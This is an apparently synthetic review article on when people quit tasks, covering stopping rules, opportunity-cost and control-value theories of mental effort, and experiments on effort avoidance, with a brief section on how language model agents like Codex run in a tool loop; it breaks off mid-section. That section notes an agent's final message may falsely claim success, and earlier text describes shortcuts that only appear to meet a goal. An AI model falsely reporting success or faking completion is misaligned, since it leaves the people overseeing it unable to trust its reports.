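# When people quit tasks: effort, opportunity-cost and sunk-cost models, and whether they predict language model agents

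## What quitting a task means and when it is the right choice

Quitting a task means openly stopping work on it before reaching its goal. Psychologists and economists have several models of when people do this. In some, people quit when something else is worth more to them, and in others when success looks impossible or what they have is already good enough. Other researchers argue that people stay too long because of what they have already put in. The same question now applies to language models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and also have to stop at some point.

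An anagram puzzle is a small example of the choice between continuing and quitting. A person might have to rearrange the letters of CALLER into another six-letter word, such as RECALL. This example comes from *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans*, in which participants had five minutes to solve as many Finnish anagrams as they could. They earned one point for each solution and could skip any puzzle. Three of the eighteen puzzles had no solution, and the experimenters did not tell participants which ones.

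After two minutes without success, the solver has four options. They can continue shuffling letters, or quit by pressing "skip" and taking no point. They can accept a lower standard, for instance by offering CLEAR and admitting that it leaves out an L. Or they can take a shortcut, an easier method that lowers the standard of the work or only appears to meet the goal, such as typing the letters into an anagram website or entering CLEAR and hoping nobody counts the letters. Whether CLEAR counts as a lower standard or a shortcut depends on whether the solver admits the L is left over, and you can't tell that from the answer sheet alone.

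People seem to treat quitting and settling for less as separate decisions. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) gave 42 undergraduates a set of multiple-choice word analogies. They picked an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then either submitted it, which won or lost two points, or clicked "I don't know", which left their score unchanged. The longer students had thought, the less confidence they had in the answers they submitted (the correlation within each person averaged −0.37). Confidence in the answers they withdrew averaged about 30% and showed no reliable trend with time. So students became willing to submit answers they were less sure of as time passed, but the confidence level at which they gave up stayed roughly the same. Giving up was also sensible, because only about 30% of the withdrawn answers were correct and submitting them would have lost points on average.

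Knowing that they will receive the answer after giving up can also reduce people's persistence. *On the prospect of knowing* (Risko, Huh and colleagues, 2017) found this in four experiments with Canadian university students, which compared people who knew they would receive the solutions to an anagram after giving up with people who would not. Those students quit openly, but easy access to an answer also makes shortcuts tempting.

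### How hard, how long, and at what cost

Effort is the amount of resources a person or system puts into a task at a given moment. Persistence is continuing to work on a task after setbacks, and researchers measure it as the time, attempts or computation spent before stopping. Someone who concentrates fully on the anagram CALLER for forty seconds and then skips it puts in more effort, but persists less, than someone who doodles beside it for five minutes.

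The literature often conflates how long people persist, how intensely they work and how hard the task feels, partly because psychologists, economists and philosophers all use the word "effort" but rarely define it, as Massin points out in *Towards a Definition of Efforts*. Persistence can be measured by timing how long someone keeps working. Research on intensity, such as the work that Gendolla, Wright and Richter (2019) review in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research*, uses cardiovascular measures. Székely and Michael (2020), in *The Sense of Effort*, suggest that the feeling of effort is the output of a cost-benefit analysis, and one family of theories ties it specifically to what else the person could be doing.

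In economics, the opportunity cost of continuing a task is the value of the best alternative the person gives up. In the five-minute test, it is the points the person could earn on the rest of the list. A sunk cost is time, money or effort that has already been used and can't be recovered, like the two minutes spent on CALLER.

Expectancy is a person's estimate of the chance that further work will succeed. For an anagram, it has two parts, the chance that a solution exists and the chance of finding it soon if it does. Earlier research suggests that people can quickly tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and *Training improves discrimination of judgements of solvability* tested this with anagrams shown for as little as two seconds. Practice made the judgments more accurate, but it did not make them better predictors of who would later solve the puzzle.

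### What a language model agent is

A language model takes in text and generates more text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A language model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model its instructions and the user's request, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The agent's work therefore consists of tokens (commands, code and the intermediate text known as a reasoning trace) and whatever the tools change on the machine. Each model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so Codex replaces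 a conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length. This can shorten the record of earlier failed attempts while the task is still running. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, whether the agent reports success, asks a question, gives up or falsely claims success, and someone has to read the message and check the work to know which happened.

### When to stop

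A stopping rule specifies whether to continue or stop, based on what is known so far. The basic rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next unit of work exceeds what that unit could gain elsewhere, regardless of the work already done.

Suppose an anagram has a solution with probability 0.5. If it has one, each minute of work finds it with probability 0.2. Solving it pays 10, and the alternative pays 0.6 a minute. A solvable anagram survives *t* minutes of work with probability 0.8^*t*, while an unsolvable one always survives. The two kinds were equally likely at the start, so after *t* failed minutes the chance that the anagram is solvable is

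0.8^*t* / (1 + 0.8^*t*).

The next minute is worth 10 × 0.2 times that chance, in other words twice the chance.

| Failed minutes | Chance that it is solvable | Worth of the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

After three minutes, another minute on the anagram is worth 0.68, more than the 0.6 the alternative yields. After four, it is worth 0.58, so the solver should quit. If the alternative yields 0.9 a minute, the solver should quit after one failed minute, even though the anagram is the same. People shift in the same direction in at least one related setting. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants waited less time for money when the average reward rate around them was higher.

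Expectancy matters just as much. If the starting chance of a solution rises from 0.5 to 0.7, with the alternative back at 0.6, the solver should hold out for eight minutes instead of four. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave people unsolvable puzzles about measuring water with jars and told them accurately how likely a puzzle was to be solvable. People worked longer when that likelihood was higher, and also when the puzzle had more possible states to search.

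With the alternative at 0.6, someone who follows the rule spends up to four minutes on each of these anagrams and solves only about 30% of them. Of those they abandon, 29% have a solution. The rule is still the best policy available, and gains 0.87 on average compared with going straight to the alternative. Allowing ten minutes per anagram gains only 0.12, and allowing eleven is worse than never starting. An abandoned puzzle that turns out to have an easy answer is therefore poor evidence that quitting was a mistake.

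Because quitting can be the right choice, experiments that treat it as a symptom are harder to interpret. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* measured helplessness without using truly unsolvable anagrams, because giving up on those may be adaptive. The experimenters used solvable anagrams, gave most of them a time limit too short to solve them, and removed the limit on a few without warning. Slowness on those few is easier to interpret as helplessness, because trying would have worked.

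Looking only one minute ahead is sometimes short-sighted, but in some problems it is enough. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, shows that in a problem with a finite horizon, looking one step ahead is optimal if, once it favours stopping, it will keep favouring stopping whatever happens next. The anagram meets this condition because every failed minute lowers the chance of a solution, and so the value of trying for another minute. So does the chapter's proofreading problem, in which each reading has a fixed cost and finds fewer misprints than the last. The proofreader should stop when the misprints another reading is expected to find are no longer worth its cost, even though some will probably remain.

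The condition fails when the reward for stopping has to fall before it rises. In the chapter's small example, stopping now gives a reward of 1, stopping after one step gives 0 and stopping after two gives 2. A solver who looks only one step ahead stops immediately and gets 1. Real problems can have this structure. Ross and Arfini (2024), in *Impasse-driven problem solving*, ran four experiments with 856 people on being stuck, which seems to be necessary for solving some problems by insight but is associated with very low solution rates. Where a breakthrough tends to follow a period without progress, the constant 0.2 a minute is the wrong model, and a minute without progress is a weaker reason to quit.

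The value of the alternative can also depend on how much time is left. *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, by Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, derives the best strategy for a game in which a player has a fixed number of button presses. Each button succeeds with its own unknown probability, and a player who leaves a button can never go back to it. The player should drop a button as soon as its failures equal its successes. A button with nine successes and one failure is worth leaving only if at least 1,385 presses remain in which to find and use a better one. When 3,632 people played with 100 presses, they broadly followed this strategy but held on to poor buttons too long, even though switching carried no penalty.

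### Past minutes as evidence

The minutes already spent affect the anagram calculation only by changing the estimated chance that a solution exists. Suppose the solver has worked for four minutes and then notices that they copied a letter wrongly. Those minutes are still lost, but they give no information about the real puzzle. The chance goes back to 0.5, the next minute is worth 1.00, and the solver should start again. Now suppose an equally able friend has just spent four minutes on the puzzle without success. If the friend's failures are as informative as the solver's own, the solver should skip the puzzle, even though they have spent no time on it themselves.

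Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a game in which several players can each try a risky option that might pay off after a random time, and can learn from one another's results. When the players' choices depend only on their current beliefs, they try the risky option too little, since each would rather let the others find out whether it pays off.

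Treating time already spent as evidence of how much remains also explains why someone might start a task, persist for a while and then quit, even if their preferences and willpower haven't changed. McGuire and Kable made this argument about waiting in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*. If a long wait so far suggests a longer wait to come, the best plan is to wait for a limited time and then give up. They found that people's predictions of the remaining delay grew with elapsed time in several everyday domains.

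Under the forward-looking rule, time already spent on a task is not a reason to continue. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue because more has been spent, when future costs and prospects are equal. Researchers disagree about how common it is and whether it is always an error. Ackerman's analogy problems offer a small test. If students were reluctant to waste the time they had already spent on a problem, they should have become less willing to opt out as time passed, continuing at confidence levels at which they would have quit earlier. Instead, the confidence level at which they opted out stayed flat. The test is noisy, because the undergraduates opted out of only three or four problems each on average and the individual trends varied widely.

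Every quantity in the anagram example is known, but outside such examples researchers have to infer what people believe and value. Choice experiments set explicit payoffs for work and its alternatives, though the stakes are usually small. Bodily measures track how hard someone is trying at a given moment. Timing people on unsolvable puzzles shows how long they persist, but they may persist because they have high hopes, find the alternative dull or want to be polite to the experimenter. Questionnaires record how people describe themselves. Records of real projects involve large sums of money, but it is often unclear what the decision-makers could have known when they carried on. With agents, researchers can read the whole log and count every token, but they disagree about what would count as an agent's opportunity cost. These sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example,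 people might try harder in the first minute of a more difficult puzzle but quit sooner, so difficulty would appear to increase effort if researchers measured heart rate and reduce it if they measured time spent.

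## Theories that treat mental effort as a price

Real solvers don't know exactly what the alternative is worth, as the solver in the anagram example did. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argued in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that people feel roughly what it is worth, and that this feeling is mental effort.

In the opportunity-cost model, some mental mechanisms, especially those of executive function (holding information in mind, planning, overriding habits), can work on only a few tasks at once. Someone who is using them to rearrange the letters of CALLER can't also use them to plan an awkward phone call. The opportunity cost of working on the anagram is the value of the best other use of those mechanisms. The mind estimates the costs and benefits of the present task relative to those other uses, and the person feels the result as effort.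 This feeling is unpleasant, so it pushes them to put less executive function into the anagram, and they do worse at it.

If this is right, the same anagram should feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room. The model can also explain why looking at a page feels easy even though it uses a large part of the brain, since the visual system has few other uses at that moment.

The feeling first affects how hard the solver works, and only later whether they keep going. The solver should quit once the other use of their attention is worth more than anything they could still gain from the anagram. The model doesn't specify exactly how the mind makes this comparison, but three formal theories have more precise rules.

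### How much control is worth exerting

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, works out how much mental control is worth exerting. It does so by choosing a control signal, which has an identity (which task to work on) and an intensity (how hard to work on it). The expected value of a signal is

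EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal).

The state is the person's current situation, including how hard the task is. The index *i* runs over the possible outcomes, and Pr is the probability of each outcome if the person uses that signal in that state. Value is what the outcome is worth, including what further work from there could bring. Cost is the mental effort of exerting that much control, and it rises with intensity.

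The table applies the formula to one minute of work on an anagram, with invented numbers. It counts only the prize and ignores later minutes.

| Intensity | Chance of solving it, if solvable | Cost | Net value: surely solvable, prize 10 | Net value: 30% likely solvable, prize 10 | Net value: 30% likely solvable, prize 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
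| High | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.20 |

If the anagram definitely has a solution, medium intensity is best, because the extra chance of solving it at high intensity doesn't justify the extra effort. If the solver thinks there is only a 30% chance that a solution exists, they should drop to low intensity. Doubling the prize makes medium intensity worthwhile again, even without rest. With the prize at 10 and the chance of a solution below 20%, the expected reward doesn't justify even low intensity, and the solver should quit. They should also quit whenever a signal for another task has a higher value.

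The benefit in this formula depends on the reward and on whether trying harder makes success more likely. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* describes two experiments that varied both. Participants performed best when they expected a larger reward and expected their effort to affect whether they got it. A larger reward may therefore fail to motivate people if the task is also harder. The formula also implies that people should make little or no effort when a task looks impossible, because trying harder would not improve their chances.

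### When returns are falling

Some tasks pay out gradually. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem*, worked out when an animal should leave a patch of food that it is using up. If *g*(*t*) is the amount gained after *t* minutes in a patch and *τ* is the time it takes to reach the next one, the long-run rate of gain is *g*(*t*)/(*t* + *τ*). This rate is highest when the animal leaves at the time *t*\* that satisfies

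*g*′(*t*\*) = *g*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *τ*).

The left side is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle of feeding and travelling. The animal should leave when the current rate falls to that average.

The same reasoning applies to a person who makes words out of sets of letters. Suppose each set contains ten words the person can find, and the number they find per minute is always half the number remaining, so they start at five a minute. If fetching a new set takes one minute, they should leave each set after about 1.7 minutes, with nearly six words found. By then their rate has dropped to 2.1 words a minute, which is also their overall average, including the time spent fetching sets. If fetching a new set takes four minutes, they should stay for three minutes and find nearly eight words, although their average falls to 1.1 words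 a minute.

In the earlier anagram calculation the alternative had a fixed value, but here its value depends on the rest of the environment, including how long it takes to switch. People should therefore persist longer on the same letters when other sets offer less or take longer to reach. The theorem assumes that returns diminish smoothly and that the forager knows the average rate of return, so it doesn't apply directly to a single anagram, which yields nothing until it is solved.

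### When more thinking would change nothing

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, asked when a computer program should stop thinking and act. Their answer can be written as

VOC(*c*) = E[maxₐ U(*a* | *c*)] − maxₐ U(*a*) − cost(*c*).

Here *c* is one more computation, such as another minute of thought, and *a* is any action available afterwards. U(*a*) is the expected value of an action given current information, and U(*a* | *c*) is its expected value given the result of the computation. "Max" picks the best action in each case, and E averages over the computation's possible results. The program should stop when no further computation has a positive value.

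In Ackerman's analogy test, a submitted answer gains two points if right and loses two if wrong. A student who is 40% sure would lose 0.4 points on average by submitting, so they should opt out. Suppose another minute of thought has a 20% chance of producing an answer they are 90% sure of, worth 1.6 points on average, and that otherwise they would still opt out. That minute is worth 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 points, before subtracting anything for the effort and time it takes. If the student is already 95% sure, another minute might raise or lower their confidence, but as long as their confidence can't fall below 50%, they will submit the same answer anyway. The minute is then worth nothing, and they should stop thinking even if they have nothing better to do.

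Calculating this value exactly would itself take a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald suggested approximations, such as considering one computation at a time. Like looking one step ahead, this can make a program stop too early. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw applied similar reasoning to self-control, weighing the chance of a better outcome against the cost of occupying shared resources, such as executive functions, for some time.

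### Does mental work use something up?

An older explanation is that people quit when their self-control runs low, regardless of what else they could be doing. Baumeister and colleagues proposed in *Ego Depletion* (1998) that all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a later version, *Conserving Self-Control Strength* (2006), Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley proposed that people also hold some of the supply back for later.

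Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, argue that the resource is not glucose, which had been a popular candidate. Executive function does not seem to depend on glucose levels, and visual processing is among the brain's largest users of glucose. If glucose were the limit, recognising faces should tire people more than multi-digit arithmetic does.

Newer metabolic proposals focus on a harmful by-product instead. *A Neuro-metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (Wiehler and colleagues, 2022) compared people who did demanding mental tasks for most of a day with people who did easier versions. In the demanding group, brain scans showed signs of a build-up of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in the lateral prefrontal cortex. That group's choices also shifted towards rewards that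 came sooner or took less effort. Wiehler and colleagues suggested that the build-up makes further use of this region more costly. The heavier workload may well have caused both changes, but the study doesn't show that glutamate caused the shift in choices.

The glutamate account fits easily into the expected value of control, because glutamate build-up would raise Cost(signal). It conflicts only with the idea that this term consists mainly of missed alternatives. The explanations predict different observations in some cases.

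| Observation | Opportunity cost | One limited supply | Metabolic by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus after hours of work | Performance recovers if the bonus outweighs the alternatives | Performance recovers only if some supply remains | Performance recovers, but needs a larger bonus than it did early in the day |
| A tempting alternative appears and the task stays the same | The task feels harder at once | The task gets harder gradually, as resisting uses up the supply | No direct change |
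| A switch to a different demanding task | Relief if the new task is worth more | Little relief | Relief if the new task uses other brain regions |

Agrawal and colleagues point out that, on a cost-benefit theory, incentives should counteract the effects of fatigue. If a bonus does this, that result rules out a completely empty supply, but not a supply with a reserve, or a by-product that makes work harder without making it impossible. Researchers also need to measure both speed and accuracy, because a tired person who speeds up for a bonus may just be making more mistakes. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, people tend to respond faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty.

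Changing the alternative to the task, but not the task itself, is more informative because only the opportunity-cost model predicts an immediate effect. Experimenters can do this by varying the value of participants' time, which is the focus of Otto and Daw's *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*.

Agrawal and colleagues describe experiments in which Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people who were doing a vigilance task, which requires sustained attention. Those who rested during the interruption did best afterwards, and those who carried on with the vigilance task did worst. Among those who switched to a different task, the group whose task overlapped least with the original did best. These results are hard to explain if all demanding work drains a single supply. They fit better with a limit on the particular mechanisms a task uses, though that limit could be a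 build-up of glutamate as easily as an opportunity cost.

More than one limit may apply at once. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy costs, opportunity costs and limits on information processing, and adds that the brain's units for effortful work weaken with continued use. If so, a bonus might restore part of a tired person's performance, and the loss that remains even with a very large bonus would be the best measure of the weakening.

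### Is effort the result of the calculation or part of it?

*Competing goals draw attention to effort, which then enters cost-benefit computations as input*, a commentary on the article by Kurzban and colleagues, reverses the article's order of events. On this view, people first sense how much effort a task takes. A competing goal then makes them notice that effort, and they count it as a cost when they decide whether to go on.

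If effort measures opportunity cost, a hard anagram should feel fairly easy to someone alone in an empty room with nothing else to do. If effort is an input, the anagram should take as much effort there as anywhere else, though the person might notice the effort less. A defender of the opportunity-cost model could answer that people can always daydream or make plans, so the opportunity cost never falls to zero. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test unless someone can separately measure the value of daydreaming.

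In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* says that healthy people could report which trials were harder, but a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex could not. Naccache and colleagues (2005), who studied the patient in *Effortless Control*, found that the patient's control on the task was nevertheless normal. So a person can exert control without feeling the effort. This fits both views, but it suggests a further test. If people quit because of the feeling, such a patient should be slow to give up on dull, demanding work.

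Kool and Botvinick, in their commentary *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control*, agreed that people weigh costs against benefits but doubted that the cost comes from missed alternatives. They thought control is costly in itself, so people would avoid it even if nothing else competed for their attention. The original model has some room for this, because Kurzban and colleagues held that opportunity costs determine effort together with other costs and benefits. But the more those other costs explain, the less opportunity costs explain. Kurzban and colleagues emphasized opportunity cost in a passage quoted in *When do we experience effort?*, where they defined subjective effort as the experienced measurement of the costs of continuing, "especially the opportunity cost".

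Gendolla and Richter raised a different problem in *Opportunity cost calculations only determine justified effort*. People generally try to conserve effort, so they use only as much as a task requires. A £1,000 prize for solving a three-letter anagram would justify a huge effort, but the solver needs hardly any. On this view, opportunity costs help set the most effort a person is willing to make, and the difficulty of the task determines how much they use below that limit. Opportunity costs would therefore affect when people quit more than how hard they work, since people would give up when a task requires more than their limit.

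People also sometimes seek out effort, for example by doing crosswords for fun, which is odd if effort is simply an unpleasant signal to do something else. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when the reward rose. How much the harder task slowed people down predicted how they responded to reward. Some apparent effort-seeking may therefore come from people for whom the harder task takes little extra effort. That wouldn't explain why someone would prefer a difficult crossword to an easy one for no reward. A cost-benefit theory can count their enjoyment of the challenge as a benefit, but this explains very little unless researchers measure the enjoyment independently of the choice.

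Carter and McCullough's commentary, *Is ego depletion too incredible?*, argued that publication bias had inflated the evidence that self-control gets worse after use, and questioned whether the effect was real. This criticism weakens the limited-resource account most. It also removes one of the findings that the opportunity-cost model was meant to explain, but that model still has to explain why mental work feels unpleasant.

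Most of these objections do not refute the general claim in the title of Kurzban and colleagues' reply, *Cost-benefit models as the next, best option for understanding subjective effort*. Kool and Botvinick also think people weigh costs against benefits, but they disagree with Kurzban and colleagues about whether alternatives create the cost of effort. If alternatives create it, removing them should keep people working, but if control is costly in itself, people will still want to stop even with nothing else to do.

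### Why the cost rises with time

An opportunity-cost theory also has to explain why an anagram task that felt fine at first can become hard to bear a few hours later, when the alternatives may be the same. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete theory must specify which alternatives create the cost and why it changes over time. They propose two that are nearly always available, processing past experience and exploring something new. Both mean giving up reward now to do better later. In their account, fatigue signals the value of processing past experience, and boredom signals the value of exploring.

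Their account of fatigue uses a standard rule from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

Q(*s*, *a*) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After acting, the learner receives reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s*′. The "max" term is the highest estimated value among the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much the estimate changes.

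Each experience changes only one estimate. Suppose someone exploring a new office walks down three corridors and finds free coffee at the end of the third. This raises their estimate for the third corridor, but they would have to walk the route twice more, or sit down and go over it in their head, before the first corridor looked any better. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the brain goes over experiences by replaying them in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and that it can't do so while working on the task. In their account, continuing to work means giving up the benefits of replay, and people feel the value of those benefits as fatigue. In Russell and Wefald's terms, rest is a computation, and it is worth doing when it might improve later choices.

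To model boredom, Agrawal and colleagues add a value of information to each option's ordinary value. One simple approximation of this added value is √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*), where *n* is the total number of attempts so far, ln is the natural logarithm and *nᵢ* is the number of attempts at option *i*. It shrinks as someone tries an option more, and slowly grows while they try other options.

Suppose a person has done 90 anagrams, which earned 0.9 each on average, and 10 number puzzles, which earned 0.2 each. With the bonus, another anagram is worth 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22 and another number puzzle is worth 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16, so the person should stay with the anagrams. If the anagrams keep earning the same, a number puzzle will be worth more than an anagram after about 30 more anagrams. The person should then switch because they have less left to learn from anagrams, even though the average reward for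 each kind of puzzle hasn't changed.

This account distinguishes fatigue from boredom, which can't be told apart by when a person stops. A fatigued person should benefit from doing nothing for a while, but a bored person needs something different to do. Agrawal and colleagues built their models partly to explain known findings, such as the benefits of rest and the fact that difficult tasks are more tiring, so those findings are only weak evidence that fatigue tracks the value of replay.

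In their model of boredom, people also move back and forth between tasks, because the value of returning to a neglected task grows while they are away. An experiment that ends the first time someone leaves a puzzle would record the switch as quitting, even if the person would have come back ten minutes later.

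## Experiments on choosing between mental work and alternatives

Most theories of mental effort predict that people will avoid it when nothing else differs, but they disagree about whether a better alternative makes people more averse to the same work. Experimenters can test both claims by setting the difficulty and pay of each option and watching what people choose. If choices change consistently when the experimenter varies only difficulty or pay, that shows the variation caused the change. However, the sessions usually last about an hour or less, the stakes are small, and people can choose only among the options offered.

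### Choosing the easier deck

In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) gave 43 people 500 choices between two decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number. People said whether blue numbers were below five and whether purple numbers were even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, where people had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about this difference. They chose the deck with less switching 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time.

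People might have chosen the easier deck to finish sooner, to avoid mistakes or to please the experimenter. To remove the first reason, Kool and colleagues told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did. Fourteen people had a higher error rate on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time. Another twelve said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after hearing what the difference was, yet they had chosen the easier one 71% of the time. So people can avoid mental work without deciding to.

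Avoiding effort can also make people persist. In another of these experiments, people won a game by completely filling or clearing a board, and sudden jumps sometimes left them closer to the opposite goal. After such a jump they stuck with the slower plan 43% of the time, compared with choosing it 34% of the time at the start of a game. Changing plans meant reversing which key to press for each colour, and people seem to have accepted a longer game to avoid that. Habit from the keys they had just been pressing may explain some of this persistence.

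The preference for easier tasks has held up in much larger samples. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which compared two different visual tasks, 46 of 50 people chose the easier one more often. However, the preference depends on how much the options differ in difficulty. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* offered two fairly close levels of difficulty and found that people were relatively indifferent overall, with some preferring the harder level.

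Some people who seem to prefer harder mental work may be choosing it for other reasons. In the first two experiments by Kool and colleagues, six of 67 people chose the harder option more than about 63% of the time. When the experimenters kept changing the colours and positions of the options, none of 37 people did, so the six may have liked a particular colour or side of the screen.

The evidence is less clear on who avoids effort most. Among 19 people in one of the card experiments, those who slowed down more when switching questions also avoided switching more (a correlation of 0.54). This suggests that people avoid what they find difficult. But in the sample of 811, people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

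### Putting a price on mental work

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid a harder task. They used the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back only requires remembering the previous letter, but in the 4-back people must hold the last four in mind and update them with each new letter.

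Twenty-five younger adults and 25 older adults practised several levels of the n-back task, then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The offer for the 1-back started at $1. It went up whenever the person chose the harder level and down whenever they chose the 1-back, and each change was half the size of the one before. The table shows how the offer would change for an imaginary person who would be equally happy with $2 for the 4-back or $1.30 for the 1-back.

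| Choice | Offer for the 1-back | Offer for the 4-back | Person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 2 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 3 | $1.25 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $1.38 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 6 | $1.28 | $2.00 | 4-back |

After the sixth choice, the offer settles at about $1.30. The person would give up 70 cents to do the 1-back instead, which is the price they put on the extra effort. The experimenters pick one of the choices at random and pay the person to carry it out, so the choices have real consequences.

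On average, younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, while older adults valued it the same as $0.40. They would therefore give up $1.02 and $1.60 respectively to avoid the harder task. These amounts rose with the difficulty of the level, even after Westbrook and colleagues accounted for people's speed and accuracy. Participants were paid for keeping up effort, not for their scores, so fear of losing money through mistakes can't easily explain the result.

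The age difference is less certain. It remained when the researchers compared older adults on the 3-back with younger adults on the 4-back, tasks on which the two groups performed about equally well. However, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis, found no significant overall effect of age on effort preferences. It did find signs of an effect for mental effort specifically, but from only a few studies.

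These prices also depend on how much money is offered. In a second experiment with 33 people, $1 for the 3-back was worth $0.60 and $5 for it was worth $3.07. If the extra effort cost a fixed 40 cents, the $5 offer would have been worth $4.60. The expected value of control model subtracts the cost of effort from the reward, so it can match this result only if an extra dollar mattered much less to people at $5 than at $1. People may instead judge effort as a proportion of what they could earn.

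The procedure also never let anyone choose a harder level for less money, so someone who found the 1-back boring and would have paid to avoid it would look like someone who didn't mind effort. A price also doesn't show which part of the task people dislike, and *Wagers for work* says it is still unknown which aspects of working memory and control people dislike most.

Card choices and prices both show that people prefer to avoid mental work. But an easier task also leaves more attention free for other things, so these results can't show whether people avoid the work because of the alternatives they would miss. To test that, experimenters need to change the alternatives and keep the work the same.

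### When time becomes more valuable

Otto and Daw changed how much people's time was worth. They ran three online experiments and analysed data from 32, 50 and 33 people. Before each trial, participants saw how much a correct answer would pay, which drifted between about 5 and 95 cents. They had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could. When recent trials had paid well, answering slowly meant giving up more money, because it delayed other trials that would probably also pay well.

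In one experiment, people had to judge which of two squares contained more dots. In a second, they had to respond to a circle's colour while ignoring which side of the screen it was on, and in a third they had to switch between judging a square's colour and its pattern. People responded faster and made more mistakes in all three when the average reward rate was high. The effect was small. In the dot task, a rise of one standard deviation in the reward rate cut the odds of a correct answer by about 13% and made responses about 1% faster.

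In the colour-and-pattern task, slower responses were no more accurate at a given reward rate, so the extra errors can't be explained by rushing alone, which can be the best strategy when time is valuable. Otto and Daw suggest that a high reward rate makes people withdraw effort by reflex, even when this doesn't help them. This supports the idea that opportunity cost affects effort, but not that people work out the best response each time. *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control*, by Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022), extended this work to brain measures.

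The reward for the current trial had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy in any of the three experiments, whereas cost-benefit theories predict that people should try harder for 90 cents than for 10. Otto and Daw suggest that the effect of the average reward rate may have masked the effect of the current reward, or that seeing a number on a screen motivates people less than receiving money. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, higher potential rewards made people faster without making them less accurate. A larger reward can increase both the benefit of trying hard now and the value of moving on quickly, so experiments that raise rewards without separating the two can find either an improvement in performance or no effect.

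None of this measures quitting directly. Participants stayed until the time ran out, and they could only choose how carefully to answer each trial.

### When to leave a set of letters

Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary task interleaving*, let people decide when to leave a task. They first gave each of 50 students one of two sets of seven letters and asked them to make as many words as possible in ten minutes. Students found about 30 words in the easier set, LNAOIET, and about 15 in the harder one, ESIFLCE. With both sets, they found words more slowly as time went on.

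In the next experiment, 24 students had ten minutes to divide between the two sets and could switch whenever they liked. They spent 59% of their time on the easier set, although the first experiment's results suggest that about 75% would have been best. They also switched nearly seven times on average. Another 24 students had exactly five minutes for each set, so switching couldn't change how they divided their time, but they still switched about five times. People may therefore switch partly for variety, as the model of boredom in the previous section would predict.

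Payne and colleagues compared four rules that people might use to decide when to leave a task, all borrowed from research on how animals search for food.

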